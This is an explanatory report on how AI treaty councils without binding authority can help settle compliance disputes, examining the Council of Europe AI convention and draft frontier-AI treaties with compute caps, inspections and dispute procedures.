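# How an international council without binding authority can help settle disputes over compliance with an AI treaty

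## What a council can do when it cannot judge

One state accuses another of training a larger AI model than their treaty allows, and the accused state denies it. The council that oversees the treaty can hear the complaint but has no power to rule on it.

Treaties that create continuing obligations often also create a standing body made up of the parties, which are the states, or in some cases the European Union, that have legally bound themselves to the treaty. This report calls any such body a council, though its official name may be commission, committee or conference of the parties. A council can usually debate, ask questions and give advice, but many councils cannot adjudicate, which means to decide a dispute in a way that legally binds the two sides. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, for instance, the conference of the parties can only help the two sides in a dispute towards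 a friendly settlement.

### Who controls the outcome

The law on settling disputes between states starts from Article 33 of the UN Charter. When a dispute is likely to endanger international peace, the states involved must "first of all, seek a solution" by one of several listed means or by other peaceful means of their choice. They have to try, but they need not use any particular method or succeed. The table follows the Charter's list and adds good offices, which the UN General Assembly named alongside the others in a 1982 declaration.

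| Means | What happens | Who controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The disputants talk to each other directly | The disputants, from start to finish |
| Inquiry | A commission or a single investigator establishes the facts | The investigators control the findings; the disputants usually decide what follows from them |
| Good offices | A third party gets the disputants talking, without proposing terms | The disputants |
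| Mediation | A third party joins the talks and may propose terms | The disputants, who may turn down every proposal |
| Conciliation | A panel examines the dispute and recommends terms | The panel drafts the terms; the disputants accept or refuse them |
| Arbitration | A tribunal that the disputants have agreed on decides the case | The tribunal |
| Judicial settlement | A standing court decides the case | The court |
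| Regional agencies or arrangements | A regional body applies its own procedures | Whoever the body's founding treaty names |

Only arbitration and the courts clearly give an outsider control of a dispute. States usually do without both. According to the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), they use negotiation more often than any other means, and it settles most disputes.

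The categories in the table are also less distinct in practice. In the 1962 dispute over West New Guinea, a "moderator" began by helping the parties draft an agenda for formal talks, but came to think that the secret, informal meetings would have to produce the agreement itself. A UN Secretary-General said that good offices "may mean very little or very much", and the same is probably true of any treaty clause that requires a council to "facilitate" a settlement.

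### Two meanings of "non-binding"

A procedure is called non-binding if a state may decline to take part, or if it must take part but may reject the result. Good offices and mediation are non-binding in the first sense, because both need the consent of every disputant. Some treaties provide for conciliation that is non-binding in the second sense. Similarly, the constitution of the International Labour Organization requires each government concerned to say, within three months of a commission of inquiry's report, whether it accepts the recommendations, but allows it to reject them.

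Parties can also be free to stay out of a procedure but bound by its result once they enter. In the *Tiger* case, one of the naval incidents that inquiry commissions have investigated, the disputants chose to use a commission and agreed beforehand to treat its recommendations as binding.

For an AI treaty, letting a state stay away seems more damaging than letting it reject the result. If the accused state never appears, the council has only the accuser's version. A state that must attend and reply can still reject the result, but it has to do so in front of the other parties, who can compare its reasons with the evidence. Compulsory attendance does not prevent stonewalling, because a delegation can sit through every meeting and say nothing useful.

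### Why courts need consent

States are legally equal, and there is no world legislature that could place them all under a court. An international court therefore gets its power over a state from that state's agreement, which may be a treaty clause, a special agreement for one case or a standing declaration.

The dispute over Japanese whaling in the Antarctic shows how much depends on the terms of that agreement. Australia sued Japan in May 2010, and the International Court of Justice decided the case, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), almost four years later. The Court could hear it only because both states had filed declarations accepting its jurisdiction, Australia in 2002 and Japan in 2007. Japan still contested jurisdiction. Australia's declaration excluded disputes about maritime boundaries and about the exploitation of waters awaiting a boundary, and Japan was entitled to rely on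 the same exclusion. The Court rejected the argument because the two countries had no overlapping claims to the waters in question. Australia had also kept the right to withdraw its declaration by giving notice. A state that expects a dispute can therefore limit this kind of consent in advance or withdraw it.

### What the parties may be disagreeing about

Several draft AI treaties would cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If one party accuses another of exceeding the cap, they may disagree about how many operations the developer used, and evidence can help settle that. They may agree on the number but disagree about what the rule means, for example whether later rounds of fine-tuning count towards the total. An agreed reading of the rule would help there. Or the accused government may admit the breach but say it was unable to comply, because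 it lacks the engineers to monitor its data centres as it promised. In that case, it mainly needs money or staff training.

Real accusations tend to mix questions of fact with questions of meaning. In the whaling case, nobody denied that Japan was killing whales under permits it had issued itself. The parties disagreed over whether the killing was "for purposes of scientific research", which the whaling convention allows. The International Court of Justice made that question answerable with evidence by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It then examined the sample sizes, the open-ended time frame and the limited scientific output.

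Dispute settlement is poorly suited to cases where a party is unable to comply, because it needs a claimant and a respondent. In a compliance procedure, a treaty body reviews whether a party is meeting its obligations, and the review can begin without another party bringing a claim. The Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission, the whaling convention's council, does something similar when it comments on research permits before governments issue them. Its assessments are not binding, and when its members disagree it generally does not adopt the majority view. The same conduct can go through both review and dispute settlement. Japan sent its research plan to the committee in 2005, five years before Australia went to court over the programme.

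### Six functions

What remains to a council without the power to judge comes down to six kinds of work.

- Convening: the council brings the disputants together. This can change whether they talk at all, and how soon.
- Clarifying: it seeks an explanation from the accused state, often by passing on another party's clarification request, a formal question that usually carries a deadline. This can change how much the other parties know, and it may expose a misunderstanding.
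- Fact-finding: it gathers evidence or appoints people to do so. This can change which facts are still open to dispute.
- Recommending: it proposes a remedy, or a reading of the rule. This can change the standard by which other states judge the conduct.
- Brokering: it works on the terms of a deal and looks for outside help to support them. This can change what each side gains by settling.
- Referring: it passes an unresolved dispute to a body with more authority. This can change who has to deal with it.

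Convening the parties can have legal consequences. Many treaties let a state take a dispute to a third party only after negotiations have failed. In the *South West Africa* cases of 1962, the International Court of Justice held that states which had already negotiated collectively in an organised body did not also have to go through "the formality and pretence of direct negotiations". On that reasoning, if a debate in an AI treaty's council failed to settle a dispute, a state could then take it to a court that both sides had accepted.

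How much weight a fact-finding inquiry carries depends heavily on how the treaty's drafters set it up. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, an inquiry commission reports the facts, and the disputants are entirely free to decide what to do next. Under the special inquiry procedure in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the disputants must treat the findings of fact as conclusive unless they agree otherwise. An AI treaty could borrow the second arrangement, so that its council could make conclusive findings of fact without having authority to rule on compliance. Access is a separate difficulty, because investigators normally need a state's consent to visit its territory.

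The most encouraging precedent for brokering in the United Nations handbook is the World Bank's mediation between India and Pakistan over the rivers of the Indus basin, which began in 1952. The two governments agreed to work out engineering measures that would increase the water supply. They signed a treaty in 1960, while the Bank and a group of countries signed a separate agreement to finance the works. The Bank could not order either government to do anything, but it could help finance works that would give them more water to divide.

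A referral to the United Nations by the treaty's council mainly adds the backing of the other parties, since any UN member can already bring a dispute to the Security Council or the General Assembly by itself. Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, the Security Council may investigate a dispute and recommend terms of settlement, but these recommendations are not binding. It should also consider that legal disputes should generally go to the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction.

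### What is missing

The council cannot give a judgment, issue an order or impose a penalty. In the whaling case, the Court found that Japan had not complied with three provisions of the convention's Schedule, the annex that holds the detailed rules. It ordered Japan to revoke its existing permits under the programme and to grant no more. The Whaling Commission had been passing resolutions about lethal research since at least 1986, but it could not issue such a judgment or order. The Court did not fine Japan, so even full adjudication may end with only a judgment and an order.

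A council that cannot judge may still be able to make rules. The Whaling Commission can amend the Schedule by a three-fourths majority, and an amendment binds every party that does not object to it.

### How advice gains legal weight

A non-binding recommendation can later affect what the treaty means through Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general code on how treaties work. The article requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account any later agreement between the parties about its interpretation or application, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement.

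In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, finished a set of conclusions on how states' later agreements and practice affect the interpretation of a treaty. They appear in an annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). The parties' agreement on what a treaty means need not itself be legally binding. A decision by a conference of the parties counts in so far as it expresses "agreement in substance" about the treaty's meaning, whatever its form and however it was adopted. Its weight depends partly on how clear and specific it is. Silence can amount to acceptance of a practice when the circumstances call for a reaction, so a state that disagrees with an interpretation has reason to object at the time. But when independent experts on a treaty body put forward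 an interpretation, a government's silence may not be presumed to mean that it accepts it.

A decision that only sets up a practical arrangement does not interpret the treaty. The parties also cannot easily amend a treaty by claiming to interpret it, since the Commission presumes that they intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it, and notes that states have not generally recognised amendment through practice.

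The International Court of Justice applied this doctrine in the whaling judgment. It accepted that the Whaling Commission's recommendations, though not binding, may be relevant to interpretation when members adopt them by consensus or unanimously. Australia relied on two resolutions. One from 1986, adopted by consensus, recommended that governments consider whether non-lethal methods would serve the research. The other, from 1995, was adopted without consensus and recommended permitting the killing of whales only in exceptional circumstances. The Court found that many of the Commission's resolutions could not count as an agreement on interpretation because they had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's. The recommendations adopted by consensus could be relevant, but they only asked governments to consider non-lethal methods and did not forbid lethal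 ones where alternatives were available.

Japan was free to disagree with the recommendations, but the Court held that the parties had a duty to cooperate with the Commission and should therefore give "due regard" to its calls for an assessment of non-lethal methods. The Court faulted Japan's research plan for lacking such an analysis and found no evidence that Japan had studied whether those methods were feasible.

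The Court went further in its 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate change obligations. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2021 their conference resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit, and it repeated this in 2023. The Court treated those decisions as subsequent agreements and concluded that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary temperature goal. As *What Does the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Kosolapova, 2026) notes, the opinion is itself non-binding, though it carries authority as guidance.

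It is unclear how far the reasoning extends. Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025) criticizes the Court for never explaining what "agreement in substance" requires and for applying the idea only to the temperature goal. Lucas Carlos Lima expects states to argue over whether particular phrases in conference decisions are political or have legal effect. As a result, governments will probably haggle harder over wording they would once have let through.

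This suggests that an AI treaty's council should interpret the treaty's terms before any state is accused of violating them. An accused state has a strong reason to withhold the agreement that would give an interpretation legal weight, and under a consensus rule, where a single objection blocks a decision, it can stop the council from adopting one. Before any accusation, governments don't know which definition of training compute they will later want, so they should find it easier to agree on one.

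## The Council of Europe AI convention: a conference that may facilitate friendly settlement

One AI treaty that states have signed, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, gives its council a part in settling disputes. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. The treaty's own council is the Conference of the Parties, where every party has representatives.

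The convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap training compute, so a dispute under it would more likely be about, say, an immigration ministry that lets an AI system reject work-permit applications and doesn't give applicants enough information to contest the result.

### One ratification out of five

The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the European Union, after a ministerial session in Chișinău on 15 May.

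Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. Once these conditions are met, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the day after the October listing, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

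Some websites wrongly describe the convention as already in force. The Council of Europe's web page *The Conference of the Parties* confusingly lists a "2nd meeting" in 2024, but the page looks unfinished, with "No XXX" in place of the treaty's number. The Conference has no parties to represent until the convention takes effect.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed the convention. China and Russia have not, and either could join only if every existing party agreed to invite it. The Conference therefore cannot currently take up a dispute between the United States and China.

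### What the dispute clause asks for

Article 29 requires parties that disagree about how to interpret or apply the convention to try to settle the matter peacefully, by negotiating or in some other way they choose, and it names the Conference as one option. Under Article 23(2)(e), the parties consult periodically to facilitate, "where necessary", the friendly settlement of disputes about the convention's application.

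The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) shows how the drafters understood the clause, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. They gave the Conference a "non-binding, consultative" role. Disputing parties may turn to it at any stage, but only by mutual consent, and they have to agree on the procedure themselves. An accused government can therefore keep the Conference out of the dispute by refusing consent.

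In the work-permit case, suppose a second government complains because its citizens are among the rejected applicants. The convention sets no deadline for the accused government to reply. The Conference has no power to inspect the system or demand the ministry's records, and there is no panel to hear the two sides and propose terms. If the talks fail, the convention provides no way to refer the dispute elsewhere. The complaining government could still go to court if both states had already accepted the court's jurisdiction, but the Conference would have no role in the proceedings.

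The accused government has less control over the use of Article 23(2)(c), which allows the Conference to make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. Neither the treaty nor the explanatory report requires the consent of a party whose conduct is in question for such a recommendation. So the complaining government could ask a general question without raising its own case. For example, Article 14 requires that people receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system has made or substantially informed, and the government could ask how much information is enough when the system has rejected a permit application.

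The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes such recommendations as a joint expression of the parties' opinion. They are not legally binding, but the parties should take them into account in good faith, and a recommendation that every party supports could later affect the treaty's legal meaning. An accused government may find it easier to accept an interpretation addressed to all parties than a finding against itself. Making these recommendations looks like the Conference's most useful power in a dispute, although it appears in a different paragraph from the one about disputes.

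### Getting the Conference to meet and decide

The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body of member governments. Under the explanatory report's stricter wording, the Conference can meet only at one of those two requests. On either reading, a single government cannot call a meeting. Canada or Japan would find it slightly harder than Norway to get one, since neither belongs to the Committee of Ministers.

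The treaty does not fix how often the Conference meets or how it adopts recommendations. The Conference's rules of procedure will presumably settle both. The Conference must adopt these rules by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. A single government could therefore delay them, and the treaty has no fallback if the Conference misses this deadline.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), by which the EU's national ministers approved ratification, states that only the EU should join, not its member states, and that it will seek 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. If all 21 current signatories ratified, the EU would then hold 27 of 47 votes. Under a simple-majority rule, it could pass a recommendation by itself, even in a dispute where it was the complainant, and the other parties together could not pass one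 against it. Other governments therefore have reason to oppose giving the EU 27 votes, or to insist on consensus for recommendations too, which would give any accused party a veto.

If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the European Commission is supposed to propose letting the member states join alongside it. An earlier draft would have given the EU one vote for each member state that was itself a party, which would mean no votes under the present plan.

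The rules of procedure are also the easiest place to remedy weaknesses in the dispute clause. According to the explanatory report, the parties must draft them to ensure effective follow-up. The rules could include a deadline for answering another party's questions, or a model procedure that parties could adopt instead of having to devise one during a dispute. The first meeting would be the time to propose these provisions, before any government has been accused of non-compliance.

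### What the Conference would know

Each party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. The earliest deadline for a first report would be February 2029. The treaty does not say that the Conference may question governments about their reports, but it lets the Conference determine the "format and the process" for these reports, which seems broad enough to include written questions and a discussion of the answers.

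Better evidence might come from inside the accused state. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The Council of Europe's explanatory report allows such a body to sit within a government department if it keeps enough distance from the people it supervises. In the work-permit case, a national data protection authority could perhaps read the ministry's files, which no Conference delegate could do. But the convention does not require these bodies to send their findings to the Conference, so a complaining government would have to rely on what the bodies publish or what the accused government chooses to share.

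The Conference may also hold public hearings with outside groups and propose ways to bring in experts to the Committee of Ministers. A hearing at which lawyers for rejected applicants described their cases would be the closest thing to fact-finding in the text, but the accused ministry would not have to attend.

### Disputes that fall outside

Article 3 excludes many of the cases governments are most likely to dispute. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these comply with international law. The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

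An accusation that a state had trained too large a model would fail at once, because the convention sets no limit on model size and training an unreleased model would normally count as research and development.

In the work-permit case, the accused government might claim that the system screens applicants for national security reasons. The convention does not say who decides whether that claim is justified. The Conference could recommend how to interpret the national security exclusion, but the EU would probably take no part in the discussion. The Commission will speak for the EU in the Conference, and the Council of the European Union has told it not to discuss or take a position on national security activities there.

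Private companies raise a different problem, because each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl, by October 2026 Norway had chosen to apply the principles directly, the EU had promised to do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine had opted for other measures. Another government could check Norway's treatment of a company against specific articles once the convention binds both of them. Against Ukraine, it would have to argue that the measures chosen were not appropriate, which is a much vaguer complaint. Parties may also amend their declarations at any time.

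Under Article 27, EU members apply EU rules among themselves on matters the convention covers. This has little effect if only the EU joins, rather than its member states, because a disagreement between France and Germany would not be a dispute between parties to the convention. Japan would presumably have to take a complaint about a French ministry to the EU. Article 27 also covers other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take part in the EU's internal market, have all signed the convention, so some of their disagreements with the EU may also come under EU rules.

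### How arbitration and the Court left the text

The dispute clause was more ambitious when negotiations began. The Council of Europe's (2022) "zero draft" of June 2022 provided that if the parties' body could not resolve a dispute, the disputants should seek a settlement by other means, including binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned". A revised draft the following January kept the same wording (Council of Europe, 2023).

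By July 2023 the clause was in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on a text. That draft also gave the Conference its "friendly settlement" task and barred the EU and its member states from using the dispute article against each other (Council of Europe, 2023). The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft no longer mentioned arbitration or the Court.

Losing both options matters less than it might seem, because they had always depended on the disputants' agreement and the final text still lets the disputants choose any peaceful means. The explanatory report ties those means to the list in Article 33 of the UN Charter. Two states that accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice could still take a dispute there, but the EU could not, because only states can be parties to cases before that court.

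A smaller change between December 2023 and the final text may matter more. All four drafts treated the parties' body as the first place to take a dispute, since they referred to disputes that body could not resolve. The final Article 29 lists the Conference as one option among several. An accused government that wanted to avoid the Conference would have found this harder to justify under the older wording.

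Negotiators of the UN's cybercrime convention, another treaty on technology, kept a clause that provides for judicial settlement. Russia led the push for the convention, and Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* suggests that Russia may have given other states a new way to bring it before the International Court of Justice over cyber operations.

### Whether anyone used the older clauses

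The early drafts followed a pattern from the Council of Europe's criminal-law treaties. Article 45 of the *Convention on Cybercrime* (the Budapest Convention), for example, lets disputants agree to take their case to an arbitral tribunal, the International Court of Justice or the European Committee on Crime Problems, which is made up of government representatives.

That committee had held a similar role under older treaties. The Convention on the Transfer of Sentenced Persons, which allows foreign prisoners to serve their sentences at home, required the committee to do "whatever is necessary" to facilitate a friendly settlement of any difficulty. The Council of Europe's *Summary report of the extraordinary meeting* (1999) lists eleven conventions that gave the committee tasks. By December 1998 it had received only one formal request from a state to carry out such a task, which Italy made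 in June 1998 in a case under the prisoner-transfer convention. The committee dealt with the request informally, and the summary does not record the outcome.

There is some evidence that governments sorted out most problems before making a formal request, though the single request might also mean that the clauses were useless. A separate group of experts on the criminal-law conventions usually met twice a year and spent part of each meeting on difficulties that its members raised. Its discussions sometimes led to recommendations, and more often to short informal notes on the convention concerned. The officials at the 1998 meeting valued this as a way to deal with difficulties before they grew into disputes. Twenty years later the Council of Europe was still instructing the same group to discuss practical difficulties between parties. The 1998 count predates the Budapest Convention, which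 opened for signature in 2001, so it does not show how often states have used that treaty's clause.

The officials also listed gaps in the friendly-settlement procedure. They asked who would handle an urgent request, since the crime committee met only once a year. They also asked who should be able to start the procedure, whether it needed written guidance and whether it should end in a recommendation. A quarter of a century later, the AI convention leaves the questions about urgency and written guidance open, and its Conference has no guaranteed annual meeting.

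### Weak or flexible

Much of the criticism during the negotiations was about whom the convention would cover. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members are national parliamentarians, regretted that the draft did not cover private and public actors equally. The Assembly called on member states to apply the principles fully to companies when they ratified. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The adopted text still lets each party choose whether to apply the principles fully to companies.

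Vague obligations are just as much of a handicap in a dispute. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, and in places need only "seek to ensure" a result "as appropriate". The Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that existing laws may be enough to comply. An accused government can usually point to some measure it has taken, and the dispute is then about whether that measure is adequate.

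The explanatory report defends this "margin of flexibility" on the ground that the parties have different legal systems and use AI in an extremely wide variety of contexts. The parliamentary committee expected the reporting duty, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the Conference to bring progress over time.

That is a reasonable hope for states that want to comply but disagree about what compliance involves. Experience with the criminal-law conventions supports it to some degree, but that experience came from experts who met regularly, and the AI convention does not guarantee regular meetings. Flexibility helps a complaining government much less when the accused government refuses to talk. The accused government can withhold its consent to the Conference's help and, as a last resort, leave the convention on three to four months' notice.

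A stronger procedure would be hard to add by amendment, because the Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment and every party must then accept it. The preamble, however, allows for further instruments on specific issues. A separate protocol with reply deadlines and a fact-finding panel could begin with the governments willing to accept them.

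## Draft treaties on frontier AI: what their councils would do in a dispute

No treaty in force limits the size of AI models, but several groups have drafted one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which its draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the institute's proposal article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposal includes a council, inspectors and a procedure for disputes. They concede that the political will for it does not exist yet and call many of its numbers guesses.

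The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. This cap is low: training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

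Scher and colleagues favor numerical caps partly because they prevent arguments about wording. Their draft counts fine-tuning as training and sets a separate cap of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. But its definitions leave open whether inspectors should add together several rounds of further training on the same model. A developer could run ten rounds just under the cap, and its government could argue that each one was legal.

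The agreement also restricts research into better training methods, and accusations about such research would be harder to resolve. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that benign AI activities are difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones.

### Five days to explain

Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another, over either a suspected breach or something ambiguous. It notifies the other government and informs the Executive Council, which oversees the agreement, and the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and monitoring. The other government must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The drafters adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and suspect even five may be too long.

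If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can ask the Executive Council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying the concern". The council then shares appropriate information it holds. It may also have the Technical Body compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend ways to resolve the issue.

An accused government cannot avoid this procedure by withholding consent, although it could under the Council of Europe convention. The time limit starts when the question arrives. The closed sessions also look useful, because engineers from both sides could go through power records and training logs without either government having to defend a position in public. A developer that had miscounted could also correct its figures there with few consequences.

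Article XI sets deadlines for the accused government to reply but none for the council to act, so a government could answer on the fifth day and then wait months for the council to do anything. The article also does not define what counts as a clarification, so a one-line denial would arguably be enough.

### What remains without the power to judge

Article XI gives the council powers well beyond facilitation. If the council determines that a party has violated the agreement, it can require extra monitoring or restriction of that party's AI activities and make the party give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions and recommend that other parties take "Protective Actions", which may include military strikes. Scher and colleagues describe the council's role as adjudication.

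Only the monitoring, the restrictions and the surrender of hardware bind the accused. Sanctions and Protective Actions depend on other governments, which are free to ignore the council's calls for them. A council with no power to judge could make the same calls, although a call for sanctions would be less convincing without a finding that the accused had broken the treaty.

If negotiators removed the council's powers to find violations and issue binding orders, it would still have the reply deadlines, information-sharing, technical sessions, recommendations and any inspections that the parties had agreed to accept. That is more than the Council of Europe's Conference has. Losing the power to find violations would probably matter most, because governments that are reluctant to impose sanctions may want an official body to establish the breach first. Losing the power to order governments to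 surrender hardware would matter less. The council has no force of its own to collect the chips, so a government that refused to hand them over would face much the same pressure with or without an order.

The draft does less to help the council broker deals or refer disputes to other bodies. Article XI gives the council no resources to offer in a deal, such as money or engineers for a government that lacks the means to monitor its data centres. Article XII lists an appeal to the UN Security Council among the steps to try before using force, but the United States and China can each veto enforcement measures there. According to the drafters' commentary, the treaty council's recommendations could also go to the General Assembly.

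Scher and colleagues also propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A council with only the facilitating powers in Article XI would suit an early stage, before governments have accepted a cap so strict that they need someone to judge compliance.

### An accused member can block the council

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Its "proactive" decisions require consensus. The draft doesn't define "proactive", but the term presumably covers a finding that a party has broken the agreement. If it does, the council could find the United States or China in violation only if the accused country agreed. In disputes between the two, the council would therefore be a facilitator, whatever powers Article XI gives it.

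Challenge inspections have the same problem. These are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request. Scher and colleagues call them a critical part of the agreement, because parties that cannot detect cheating will fear it. Under Article X, the council must first approve the inspection by consensus. The host government then has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles as they leave. No party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year on its territory.

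Both the inspected party and the party that asked for the inspection must also approve the inspectors. The Technical Body keeps lists of approved inspectors to make this easier. An accused government that had let the vote go through, perhaps to avoid looking guilty, could still try to stall by objecting to the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues include these vetoes because they think that an agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of both powers, and that each will insist on checking the other for itself. They therefore rely heavily on national technical means, a state's own instruments for watching others, such as satellites and signals interception. The parties promise not to interfere with these instruments. The Technical Body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China.

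Each of the two would therefore already have a good deal of evidence when a dispute began, and a veto of an inspection would add to its suspicions. The veto would not prove much, though, since a government might also turn inspectors away to protect military secrets unrelated to AI training.

Other parties would be in a weaker position. If Brazil were accused, for example, it would have no veto, and the two council members could jointly order an inspection or demand its chips. If Brazil accused an American developer, the United States would have to reply within five days but could block almost everything after that. The United States could also block an inspection of one of its allies. The council could invite selected parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote. The only guaranteed meeting of all the parties would be a review conference every three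 years, so a government that refused to explain itself would seldom have to face them all.

### A council of fifteen

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Article XI is almost identical, but its Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. Eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection. An accused member may vote in its own case, but it can defeat the request only if seven other members also withhold their support.

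The accused government could also block the vote with fewer allies. The council needs ten members, two-thirds of the total, for a quorum, so the accused and five friendly governments could prevent a decision by staying away. The accused can object to the inspectors in this version too.

Some features of the If Anyone Builds It draft would suit a council that cannot judge disputes. A conference of all the parties meets at least once a year and considers compliance matters that the council reports to it. The treaty's agency keeps details of declared training runs confidential unless it determines that a run breaks the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to decide for itself whether there was a violation. A weaker council could borrow this disclosure rule by having its staff release the facts of a disputed run and letting each government draw its own conclusion.

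The agency also has a division that answers questions from governments and researchers about which research the treaty restricts, so a government could settle a doubtful case before anyone accuses it. When the council considers technical changes, its members have 24 hours to reach consensus, after which a majority decides. The same rule could set the missing deadline for the council in a dispute.

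No single member could veto a decision in the larger council, but to join it, the United States and China would have to accept that a majority of other governments could send inspectors into their data centres. If either refused, the better voting rule would be of little use, because most frontier AI development takes place in those two countries.

### The threat of force

Both drafts allow force. Under Article XII, a party may take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the party must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish a statement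 of its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the requirements.

Article XII does not require a party to wait for the council to find a violation, or even to complain to the council first. The party judges the evidence itself. The standard is also easier to meet than it appears, because Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A disagreement over how to count the operations in one training run could therefore give a government grounds under the treaty for an attack, although it would still have to show that the attack was necessary and proportionate.

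Those grounds might not be valid under general international law. The drafts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties.

The council reviews each Protective Action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use its Article XI powers against the party that took it. In the two-member version, however, the United States or China could presumably veto a finding about its own attack.

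Under Article I, the dispute procedure is meant to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues hope its timetable is "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings", but accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The threat of attack would give an accused government a reason to reply early and let inspectors in, but it might equally persuade a guilty one to hide its chips better. The bigger difficulty is that the two founding members are unlikely to get a ruling in a dispute with each other. A worried government can realistically wait for an explanation and perhaps an inspection, but a large data centre could finish a run just over the cap before the five days were up.

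The accuser would have a better reason to wait for the clarification procedure to finish if training paused in the meantime. The Technical Body can already order a pause when monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying capabilities. Negotiators could extend that power to any disputed run for as long as the procedure lasts. An accused council member could veto the order, but it would then have to explain why a compliant run could not pause for five days.

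The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving the treaty and, during that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. After leaving, the state could still face Protective Actions, including attack. These terms make withdrawal much less useful for escaping a dispute than it is under the Council of Europe convention, but they might also discourage governments from joining.

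### Whether accused governments want to comply

A council that can only facilitate is most useful when accused governments generally want to comply. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues for constraints on AI development and deployment that governments can verify and independent auditors can examine. If both arguments are right, an innocent government would want to clear its name, and an audit could help it do so without waiting for a council to vote.

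The American think tank NIPP (2026) expects China to cheat. It argues that Beijing favours arms control for AI because American law would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China did. It compares this to Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. If NIPP is right, China would use a five-day clarification period mostly to prepare a cover story.

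NIPP's claim about Beijing's intentions is hard for outsiders to test, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the accused government's own account to settle a dispute. Records that nobody can alter undetected would be useful whether or not the claim is true, because they would help an innocent government prove its case and make a dishonest one easier to catch.

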